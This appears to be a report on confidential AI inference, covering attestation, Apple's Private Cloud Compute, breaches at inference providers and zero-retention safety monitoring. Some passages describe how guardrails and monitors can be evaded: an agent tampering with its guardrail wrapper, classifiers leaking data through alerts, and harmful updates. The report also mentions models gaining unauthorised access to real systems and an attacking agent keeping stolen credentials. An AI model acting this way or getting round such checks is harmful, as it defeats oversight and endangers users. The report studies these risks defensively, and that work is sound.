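Hardware makers have started moving to post-quantum cryptography. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's move from SGX to TDX will add it, and Intel (2026) advertises itself as the first processor maker with "Post-Quantum Ready" platforms. Buyers have reason to ask whether that label covers the signature on attestation reports, since a processor can use post-quantum cryptography for one purpose and ECDSA for another. For TPMs, which are separate security chips, the industry has issued a definition that buyers can use to test sellers' claims of post-quantum readiness, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026).

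The matter became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now used to secure the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

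The statement is not grounds for calling attestation broken, because it does not specify whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms. A practical attack on the signature scheme would allow forged reports, while an attack on key exchange could expose recorded prompts even if every report had been genuine.

A customer whose data will stay sensitive for decades has good reason to ask for post-quantum key exchange now. A cautious design would also require both an old and a new type of signature on each report, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated schemes. The new scheme could be flawed too. Days before the announcement, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the family that includes ML-DSA. Ferry (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA*, warns against confusing that work with the government's warning about current cryptography,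 and Anthropic and OpenAI say the two are unrelated.

Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed a faster move to the new standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Intel, AMD and Nvidia did not sign it. This is weak evidence about their plans, but attestation cannot move to post-quantum signatures without them.

### Proving that a safety check ran

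Attestation can provide evidence about safety measures as well as privacy. A developer who offers an agent to the public may claim that a program called a *guardrail* checks all of the agent's actions or answers. Users cannot tell whether the developer has switched the guardrail off to save money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer to prove, without revealing how the agent works, that the guardrail ran.

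The developer places an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a trusted execution environment, which measures it by taking a cryptographic hash of its code. The wrapper then loads the private agent. Every message, tool call and answer has to go through the wrapper.

The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) from the user's message *x* and the agent's response *r*. The hardware signs *d* together with *m*, the measurement of the wrapper. The user compares *m* with a measurement calculated from the published code, and *d* with a hash of the conversation. The agent's instructions stay secret because the measurement doesn't cover them. If the hardware and the wrapper work as intended, the developer cannot produce a valid proof for a response that skipped the guardrail.

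Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Users of these enclaves have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The team changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. Sound cryptography should always catch such changes, so the result mainly shows that the team had implemented it correctly.

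Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing a proof took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost about 18 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole protected system has to fit in memory.

According to the paper, a proof of guardrail is not a proof of safety. One of the guardrails it tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of real chats, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Publishing the guardrail's code also helps a dishonest developer, who can experiment in private until a harmful answer gets through. A financial news agent could then give users false advice accompanied by a valid proof.

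The agent might also find a way around the wrapper. If it can run any command inside the protected environment, it may be able to interfere with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only written instructions for the agent, with no executable code.

Two details of the experiment weaken the proof further. Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, so the hardware attestation covered the code that sent the request but not the model that answered it. In the version built for chat apps, the signed hash covered the agent's response but not the user's question, so a developer could take an approved answer of "Yes, that is safe" and present it, with its valid proof, as the reply to a different question.

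## Cloud AI services built so that the provider cannot read prompts

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-documented attempt to build a consumer service with these techniques. Apple launched it in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. At first it ran only on servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of the software in iPhones and Macs. Apple calls each server a *node*.

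### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the service, and the table lists the main components that enforce each. The Secure Enclave is a separate security processor inside Apple's chips. A load balancer distributes requests among the nodes.

| Requirement | What it demands | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A node uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards | The program that runs the model deletes each request's data, and the Secure Enclave creates a new random disk key at every restart without saving the old one |
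| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy depends only on parts that engineers can constrain and analyse | The phone encrypts the request for the nodes themselves, so load balancers and other equipment never have the key |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage | The nodes have no remote login, debugger or general-purpose logging, and they refuse to run any program that Apple has not signed |
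| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without attacking the whole system | A relay hides the phone's internet address, an anonymous credential replaces the user's name, and only a few nodes can decrypt each request |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can confirm that the nodes run the software they inspected | Apple records every release in a transparency log, and phones refuse to send data to a node whose software is not in it |

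After a restart, nobody can read what was on a node's disk, because the encryption key no longer exists. Deletion from memory is a weaker protection, because the software has to delete each request's data correctly every time. Apple allows for mistakes by regularly replacing the areas of memory that handled user data, so anything left there by accident should not last long.

The rule about signed programs keeps an administrator from reinstalling remote login. Every program on a node must be on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. The node also blocks the creation of new code while it runs. An intruder who found a bug would therefore struggle to add a program that copied prompts.

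Engineers still need to know when a node is failing, so nodes can send out logs and performance figures, but only in formats Apple has fixed in advance. Apple's staff review these formats to make sure they cannot carry user data, so the reviewers are also part of the trusted computing base.

### One request, from phone to deletion

Suppose a user wants a diagnosis explained, and the phone's own model is not good enough.

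1. The phone puts together a request containing the prompt, the name of the model it wants and some settings.
2. It asks a load balancer which nodes are available. This message travels through a relay that another company runs, so Apple does not see the phone's internet address. A single-use credential shows that Apple has authorised the request.
3. The load balancer suggests a few nodes that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it cannot send a particular person to a particular node.
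4. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares its measurement with the transparency log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it.
6. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
7. The node deletes the request and the answer.

The credential must show that Apple authorised the request without revealing whose request it is. Apple uses a *blind signature*, which lets it sign a number it cannot see. In a toy version, Apple's public numbers are 33 and 3, its private number is 7, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33.

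- The phone picks 9 as its credential and disguises it by multiplying by 2³, which gives 6.
- Apple raises 6 to the power of 7 and sends back 30.
- The phone removes the disguise by dividing by 2, which leaves 15.
- Later, the phone presents 9 and 15 together. Apple raises 15 to the power of 3, gets 9, and knows that the signature is its own.

Apple had seen only 6 and 30, so it can't tell which phone it signed the credential for. Real credentials use numbers hundreds of digits long.

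Encrypting each request for only a few nodes limits the damage if an attacker controls one node. In a hypothetical system with 10,000 nodes, where each phone encrypts its request for 10 of them, a single compromised node could decrypt about one request in 1,000, and the attacker could not choose whose. A person who sent 700 requests would still have about a 50% chance of at least one being exposed. The attacker would not know who had written it unless the text contained identifying details, as a question about a diagnosis might.

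Apple planned for skilled attackers with physical access to a server, whereas Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple then issues the certificate that phones check for.

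*OpenPcc* objects that Apple vouches for its own hardware. The outside observer partly answers this objection, but the phone checks only a certificate that Apple signed.

Researchers can download every release and run a slightly modified version on a Mac. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, and the rest is available only in compiled form, which is much harder to read. Apple also gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding it to the log. A harmful release would leave a permanent record, but it could handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

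### The extension to Google Cloud

In 2026 Apple began running some of its models in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company built its new models with the technology behind Google's Gemini, and that the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use, would run on Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud.

The five requirements stayed the same, but instead of Apple's chips, these servers use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, and Titan, a security chip made by Google. TDX has known weaknesses, including vulnerability to the DDRop attack.

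Apple added its own protections. Its rules on publication and staff access also cover the software underneath the virtual machine, because Apple does not rely on the hardware alone to keep that software out. The keys are in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input, so a bug in the program that first reads a request should not expose them.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Like Sakurai's certificates, the ledger should exclude a chip in a private laboratory, but it would probably not exclude a listed machine that somebody has tampered with.

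Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. If one of the two is Google's Titan, protection against Google depends on the other root, because Google also owns the machines that Titan attests. TEE.fail showed that the two attestation reports must also come from the same machine.

The new arrangement partly addresses *OpenPcc*'s objection, because Apple no longer makes the chips or owns the building, but Apple still decides which software its phones will accept. Google would have to defeat the hardware protections to read a prompt, although it is in a good position to try.

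Not all of these protections existed at the start. Apple said the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer. Until the set was complete, early users had an incomplete guarantee and Apple's promise to complete it.

### How other services compare

Other companies have built or designed similar services, but they differ greatly in how much an outsider can check.

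| Service | What is published | Who can check it | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Private AI Compute | Descriptions of the design, but no source code or compiled software | Users' devices can check attestation reports, but outsiders cannot inspect the software they describe | AMD's processors, Google's own AI chips and certificates, and Google's unpublished software |
| Meta Private Processing (for WhatsApp) | A description of the design, and software measurements in a log that another company runs | WhatsApp checks the measurements, and researchers can examine the software that Meta releases | The chip makers, Meta's software, and a connection that Sardar's team still considered open to relay attacks in September 2026 |
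| OpenAI Private Inference | A white paper | Few people so far, since it was only a small pilot in November 2026 | The chip makers, and OpenAI's account of the design |
| Anthropic's confidential inference paper | A design written with Pattern Labs, but no software | Readers can assess the reasoning, but there is no service to test | Whoever builds it, and the cloud company's guarantee that nobody has stolen its hardware's signing keys |
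| *OpenPcc* | Source code and a way to rebuild the software exactly | Anyone with suitable hardware | Intel and Nvidia, including Intel's online service for checking reports |

Cohere's Model Vault gives a business its own dedicated environment, which Cohere manages. Separate machines keep out other customers but not necessarily Cohere, so a buyer who wants an inability guarantee should also ask for attestation that covers Cohere's staff.

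*OpenPcc* contradicts itself about Google. Its comparison table gives Google full marks for having one company run the service and another vouch for the hardware, but its text criticises Google for doing both. The criticism is fair for Google's AI chips, though the main processors come from AMD.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the same design could also let a cloud company run a developer's model without the company being able to copy it. They suggest that the developer of a model with dangerous capabilities might even want to keep the model's parameters out of its own staff's reach from the start of training. That could make theft harder, but it doesn't protect users' privacy unless the system also protects their prompts.

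*OpenPcc* also gives the most useful figures on how much these protections slow a service. The researchers compared the prototype, running its 8-billion-parameter model, with the same service without the protected hardware or the privacy checks. They tested 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The median increase in the wait for the first token was 6.7%, and the median drop in output speed was 3.8%. The worst case was a 28.9% longer wait, for a single short prompt that gave the GPU very little work.

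A complete attestation took about two seconds, mostly because the server had to contact Intel's and Nvidia's checking services. If 100 requests share the result, attestation adds about 22 milliseconds to each.

The results are encouraging for a small model, but the user's program, the gateway and the server all ran on the same physical machine, and the figures leave out the internet and the anonymising relay. The prototype also accepts processors that Intel reports as "OutOfDate", which means they may lack a fix for a published flaw. A hospital would probably want a stricter rule.

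### What these designs rule out, and what they leave open

If a service like Apple's works as described, the provider cannot keep a log of prompts, because the nodes store nothing and cannot send the text elsewhere. It cannot train on the prompts either, since that would require a copy. Its staff cannot read them during an outage or out of curiosity.

Someone watching an encrypted connection can sometimes infer what a user is asking about, because encryption does not normally hide the length or timing of messages. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, so the sizes of the encrypted packets roughly follow the lengths of the words. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published an attack called Whisper Leak that used packet sizes and timing to tell whether a user was asking about a particular topic. It was highly accurate for many of the 28 models they tested. A provider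 can reduce the leak by padding the packets with random data, which uses more bandwidth, or by sending the answer in larger pieces, which makes users wait.

The security company NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute in 2025 and found that, under some conditions, the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who sent a request. Google judged the risk low because many people use the service at once.

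Another leak comes from the *KV cache*, the intermediate results that a model stores while it reads a prompt. If two prompts begin with the same words, a server can save work by reusing the first prompt's results for the second. But the second user then gets a faster answer, and can infer from the speed that somebody else had sent those words. *OpenPcc* cites research showing that shared caches leak prompts in this way, and that a cache's contents are enough to reconstruct a prompt. The system it describes wipes the cache before each answer leaves the server, so later prompts cannot reuse the results.

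As with a model on the phone, the guarantee does not cover what the user's own apps do with the answer. It also does not cover what the model sends to outside tools. A model that searches the web for a rare disease on a patient's behalf reveals the disease to the search engine, even if the server protects the original prompt.

### Two million planted secrets

Most AI services have no such protections and offer only a promise, such as zero data retention. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, found a way to test some of these promises using *canary tokens*, which are planted secrets that alert their owner when somebody uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on about two million prompts that contained these tokens.

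*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moore's team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Every prompt contained its own web links and login details, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Nobody else had these details, so if someone tried a key, the team knew which prompt had leaked and which provider had received it.

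The team found attackers stealing data from three providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Real customers' prompts were passing through the same systems, so Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

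*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that, at the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention setting. An honest provider can respect that setting by discarding the prompt after processing it, but an intruder can copy the prompt during processing.

Some prompts leaked without any break-in. In one marketplace, requests went to whichever reseller offered the lowest price, and a reseller could switch on logging and read them. Separately, the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention.

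Dragos didn't name the laboratory. A few days later the Chinese company MiniMax announced that its security monitoring had been extracting links from some requests, storing them and automatically visiting some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It said it had turned this off for the affected routes, deleted the stored links, and found no sign that the prompts or answers had reached anyone else. It is reasonable for a security system to scan links for malicious sites, but storing them meant that MiniMax kept part of what customers had asked it not to keep.

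Many of the affected customers had probably never chosen the company that ran their model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, responded on 22 November by removing three of them. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 *endpoints* (each is one provider's access point for one model), in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the study had found no breach of its own systems.

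The method can miss a lot of misuse, since a thief who wants business plans may ignore an Amazon key, and a provider could train on the prompts without trying the key. The number of breaches it found is therefore a minimum. An opened link is also weaker evidence than a used key, because an automatic security scan can open a link without anyone reading the prompt. Still, the study gave customers a practical chance they had lacked to catch certain kinds of misuse. That makes contractual penalties more effective against a provider that tolerates theft, though not against one that secretly trains on prompts.

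### Three failures in protected services

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three companies that offered confidential computing. Their protection failed for different reasons, none of which involved breaking the encryption in the chips.

Phala sells only private inference. According to Miller, it was apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed, though OpenRouter has not named them. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The intruder also needed access to a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment. Miller argues that the hardware should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

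The assurance depended on the protection being switched on, and it was not. A customer who insists on a valid attestation report should be able to avoid an unprotected server. But OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, at 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and people who reach a provider through an intermediary may never check a report themselves. Phala also had an earlier warning, because the developer Steve Phillips had reported similar problems with live traffic passing through software in a bypass mode.

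**NEAR AI.** In early November an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI used to run its models. SGLang was inside the protected environment, where it had to read prompts to answer them. An administrative function had no password, and a separate mistake in NEAR AI's own software exposed it to outsiders.

NEAR AI (2026) reported that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that had no hardware protection. NEAR AI said it had found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations from its chat service. It has since fixed the flaw.

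The system's security depended on the code inside the boundary being safe, and in this case it was not. Customers could not have learned of the problem through attestation, because the machine had started with software that NEAR AI had approved. Apple planned for this kind of failure by blocking unsigned code and separating the program that first reads a request from the rest of the software. Those measures make a bug less useful to an attacker, but Apple's nodes also run complicated software that must read the prompt.

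Venice resells access to private models and offers what it calls end-to-end encryption. The service encrypts each answer with a key that the user supplies. In November a researcher who uses the name KTibow reported that this key passes through Venice's server outside the encrypted part of the request, so a dishonest employee or an intruder there could replace it and read the answers.

The answers would be exposed even if the chips worked perfectly, because the design relied on nobody interfering with data it left unprotected. KTibow reported a weakness rather than a known theft, but the weakness undermines Venice's claim that users need not trust the company.

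Miller notes that providers using confidential computing together handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the providers it removed. OpenRouter removed only three companies, so this is weak evidence that protected services are more dangerous than ordinary ones. A company that advertises privacy may also attract more valuable prompts and more determined attackers.

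### Who checks the checkers' evidence

Outsiders could inspect the software that NEAR AI and Venice both relied on, and several people had done so. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only one piece of NEAR AI's software separated those functions from the internet. Teemoon admits in its account of the incident that its audits had "recorded the open door". But it did not notice that this piece of software had a flaw, or that one of the control functions could run an attacker's code.

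The warning was public for about three months before the attack, and NEAR AI never set the password. Reviewers can use a transparency log and published code to find problems, but neither requires the provider to fix them.

Volunteers had written four reviews of the Venice code since March, including one by Miller, and all had missed the flaw that KTibow found. If four reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a flaw and worked independently, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. In practice, reviewers tend to follow the same methods and look in the same places, so they are not independent. Checking that a report is genuine and matches the published code is a well-defined task, but noticing that a key travels outside the encryption requires thinking about the whole system.

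Professional reviewers have done very little of this work. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack by the company zkSecurity. NEAR AI and Phala both build on dstack. He knows of no private inference provider of this kind that pays people for reporting flaws in this software through a *bug bounty*. Apple does pay for reports of flaws in Private Cloud Compute, and it offered up to $1 million for the most serious ones when it opened the system to researchers in 2024.

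The number of flaws outsiders have found in a service is a poor basis for ranking it, because that number depends partly on how much the provider has published. KTibow could find the problem at Venice because Venice's documentation described how the key travelled. Google has published neither the source code nor the compiled software of Private AI Compute, so a volunteer looking for the same mistake there would have much less to examine.

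## Safety monitoring and software updates as exceptions to the guarantee

If someone uses a private AI service to plan a break-in at a hospital's computer network, a provider that cannot read prompts cannot investigate the attack or warn the hospital. It can still run each prompt through a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" or "possible cyberattack", before discarding the prompt. But an attacker can split the work into prompts that look harmless on their own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

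To connect two conversations, monitoring software has to remember something about the first. This memory matters more with agents because they can work for a long time and share tasks. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

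### The retention dispute of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that is only for approved partners. To use either one, businesses had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, including those of customers who used the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic said it would not train on the data and would log any human access to it. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats for safety purposes.

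Customers with zero-retention agreements could keep using older Claude models on the old terms. Many, especially in regulated industries, found the new terms hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that letting another company hold its data may require a business to notify its customers and update their contracts. Rules also restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so these businesses wanted their own staff to do any human review.

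Anthropic defended the rule in an August risk report, conceding that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, which looks for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff see them. The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

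A day later Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required data in their own cloud accounts. In *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, Popular AI (2026) objected that a mandatory copy would still exist. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

OpenAI began a phased release of its system on 22 September. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. It works on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's is due soon. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention in the meantime,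 but Anthropic may change or withdraw that arrangement. Neither company's system covers consumer accounts.

### What each design stores and who can read it

OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing in two forms, one for customers with zero data retention and one called Private Retention.

| | OpenAI, with zero data retention | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
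|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Prompts and answers that a classifier flags or a sampling rule selects, for 30 days | Flagged content and a sample of requests | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| Where | The customer's cloud storage | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record if the customer switches on its own keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
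| What reads the data | OpenAI's automated safety software | OpenAI's automated safety software | Anthropic's automated software, or the cloud company's on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services |
| What comes out | A category and severity for OpenAI, and a full alert for the customer | The same | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or answers |

The first column relies partly on *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective. Convective points out that the customer must not delete the records early, and that OpenAI keeps an index of them and a reference to where they are stored.

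In OpenAI's general system for customer-managed keys, OpenAI and the customer share control of a record. OpenAI generates a key that encrypts the data, and the customer's key service holds a master key that encrypts the first key. To read the data, OpenAI's software has to send the customer's service a request to decrypt the first key. The customer can log or refuse these requests, but refusing would also stop the safety monitoring, and OpenAI might then stop serving the customer.

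These keys protect only the stored copy. The model must read a prompt to answer it, and the safety software must read a record to check it. Neither company's announcement describes hardware that would prevent the company from accessing the data during these steps. By this report's definitions, customers get an inability guarantee for the stored records at best, and a promise for everything else.

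Both announcements omit important details. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) does not give the number of alert categories or any way for outsiders to check which software reads the records. It promised a technical white paper, and OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to one for details of Private Retention. Anthropic's announcement does not specify the length of the rolling window or what Anthropic learns when its software flags a customer. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that chooses only the first may not have ruled out review by Anthropic's staff.

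Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but difficult to verify. He also expects it to shift investigative work to customers. OpenAI's staff have not seen the prompt when they act on an alert, so a customer contesting a false alarm may have to hand over the text it was trying to keep private.

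OpenAI has also reserved a wider exception, called Safety Retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag.

Another exception applies to all customers, even those with zero data retention. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans the images that customers upload and keeps any that its classifier flags, so that a person can review them. The reason is compelling, but classifiers make mistakes, and a mistaken flag exposes the whole image to a reviewer. In 2021 Google flagged photographs that a father had taken of his son for a doctor, and closed the father's account.

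### How much an alert can reveal

The size of an exception can be calculated if the system sends out only alerts in a fixed format. Suppose, for illustration, that each alert names one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 possible alerts. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Five such answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, because 2⁵ = 32, so the contents of an alert carry at most 5 bits. By comparison, a page of 2,000 characters takes up 16,000 bits when stored at 8 bits per character.

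If a customer triggers three alerts in a month, the alerts' contents reveal at most 15 bits. Their timing adds a little more, up to 10 bits per alert if the provider can tell which of 1,000 requests caused it, since 2¹⁰ is slightly more than 1,000. The system could hide most of the timing information by sending alerts in a daily batch, but the provider would then learn of an attack hours late.

Even a few bits can cause serious harm. An alert for "biological weapons, severe" could reveal that a drug company has a secret project, or lead to the company losing access to the model. The calculation gives an upper limit on how much text can escape, which is useful mainly because it rules out a hidden copy of the prompts.

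The limit on the total is meaningful only if the classifier's code is fixed and customers can attest it. If the provider could secretly change the classifier, an alert of "Cyberattack, severity 2" might mean that a prompt mentions a merger. The new classifier could also raise an alert for every request. For a customer who sends 10,000 requests a day, that would be 50,000 bits a day, enough for more than 6,000 characters of text.

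Keeping records for 30 days makes this worse, because the provider can scan the same record repeatedly with different classifiers. If a prompt contained a 128-bit encryption key, 26 scans that each revealed five new bits would recover it. If the classifier also writes the alerts, a new version could attach the prompt to them.

A better design would put a small, separate program between the classifier and the provider. The program would pass on only the 32 permitted alerts, and no more than, say, ten a day for each customer. Even a malicious classifier could then send out only 50 bits a day in the alerts' contents. That would still be enough to reveal the encryption key in three days, so the classifier needs to be fixed as well.

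Attestation can enforce both rules if someone has examined the code. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes using attestation this way to restrict data to a stated purpose.

However, a permanently fixed classifier would soon become ineffective as attackers learned what it misses, so the provider has to keep improving it. Publishing the classifier would also let attackers practise against it in private. One compromise is to publish the program that limits the alerts, let independent auditors examine each new classifier confidentially, and record its hash in a transparency log. Customers would have to trust the auditors, but a bad classifier that got past them could leak only a little each day.

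### Who controls the updates

Every protected service needs software updates, and whoever can sign an update can use it to remove the inability. Apple, for example, could sign a program for its servers that saves prompts. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates among the challenges for private AI services. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure.

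An update can expose stored prompts if the key service gives the decryption key to any software the provider has signed, but it cannot recover prompts that the old software has already deleted. A customer can prevent this exposure by having the key released only to software whose measurement it has approved, but then it must approve every update or the monitoring stops.

| Remedy | How it limits a harmful update | Cost when a fix is urgent |
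|---|---|---|
| Public logging before use | Customers' devices refuse software that is not in a transparency log | Very little delay, but the published fix may show attackers the flaw before every server has it |
| A waiting period | Reviewers have time to examine the update before it handles any data | Servers keep running the flawed software, or the provider shuts them down |
| Several signers | One person or company cannot release an update alone | The provider has to reach enough signers quickly |
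| Refusal by the customer's device | The device sends data only to versions that the customer has approved | Customers who approve the fix late lose the service or keep using the flawed version |

Public logging is the least burdensome of these, but a waiting period could stop a harmful update before it handles any data. It would also leave known flaws open for longer. When an attacker broke into NEAR AI's servers through its model-running software, a rule requiring a week's notice before updates would have forced the company to choose between leaving the flaw in place and closing the service.

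The number of signatures required strongly affects how often an urgent fix is blocked. Suppose each of five signers has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable on a given night. Requiring all five signatures would block the fix about 41% of the time, while requiring any three would block it less than 1% of the time. The signers should not all work for the provider, which could instruct them all to sign, either by choice or under a court order. A secret order is much harder to carry out if the signers are outsiders in different countries, but they also need enough expertise to understand what they are signing.

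Customers have the most control when their own devices can refuse, provided that someone other than the AI provider writes the software on those devices. Apple both provides the AI and updates its customers' phones, so it could remove the phones' check of the transparency log. A hospital that runs its own checking software avoids this problem, but it needs someone to evaluate each new version, and most small customers would have to delegate that job.

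These remedies work better together. Ordinary updates could wait a week in the public log, while an urgent fix could skip the wait if four of the five signers agreed. The fix would still appear in the log immediately, and customers' devices would stop accepting it after a week unless reviewers had approved it. Anyone trying to sneak in a harmful update would probably call it urgent, so customers with very sensitive data might prefer to refuse all urgent fixes and accept a few days without service.

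### Should the provider be able to look at all?

The main argument for monitoring is that it often protects people who are not customers. A hospital whose network is attacked, or a city exposed to a biological weapon, never agreed to the attacker's privacy terms. The calculation of when a guarantee is worth its cost included only the customer's losses, and with a sufficiently dangerous model the losses to others could be far larger. In July, Anthropic had also reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Monitoring could reveal such behaviour even when the customer is honest.

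Sending the results to the customer works well when the culprit is a rogue employee, a thief with stolen credentials or an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a customer who is the attacker would ignore the warning, so the provider has to receive some signal itself, as it does in OpenAI's design. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under its temporary zero-retention arrangement, but these would have to catch an attack without a month of stored prompts.

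Opponents fear that once a provider can scan prompts for one purpose, it will end up scanning for others. In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones check photographs against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Governments could easily make a similar demand of an AI provider whose classifier already has eight categories, since the provider could add a ninth. Anthropic's decision to override its zero-retention agreements also showed how quickly a provider can change its terms when it believes safety requires it.

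But the events of 2026 also show that access can narrow. Within three months of imposing its rule, Anthropic had offered businesses a version in which they hold the data and no Anthropic employee needs to read it. It did so after consulting more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, while a competitor was offering an alternative. Consumers had much less bargaining power, and Anthropic still keeps their chats.

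The case for some monitoring of the most capable models is strong, since a service that hides everything would also hide what its most dangerous users do. The fear that monitoring will expand is a good reason to put its limits in attested code. Adding a ninth category would then change the code's measurement, and customers' devices could refuse to send their prompts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers customers this ability in the announcements of their monitoring systems.

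## Restricting what an AI agent can do: sandboxes and permissions

Encryption and attestation limit what a provider can learn from a customer's data, but not what an agent does with the customer's own files, passwords and accounts. An agent that writes software often runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files, run commands and download code. One mistaken command could erase the developer's work, and a prompt injection could make the agent send the developer's passwords to an attacker.

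A *sandbox* limits the files, network connections and system functions that a program can reach. It gives the same protection whether an agent has misunderstood its task, found a shortcut nobody wanted or followed an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandboxes around three of the company's products and how some of those sandboxes failed.

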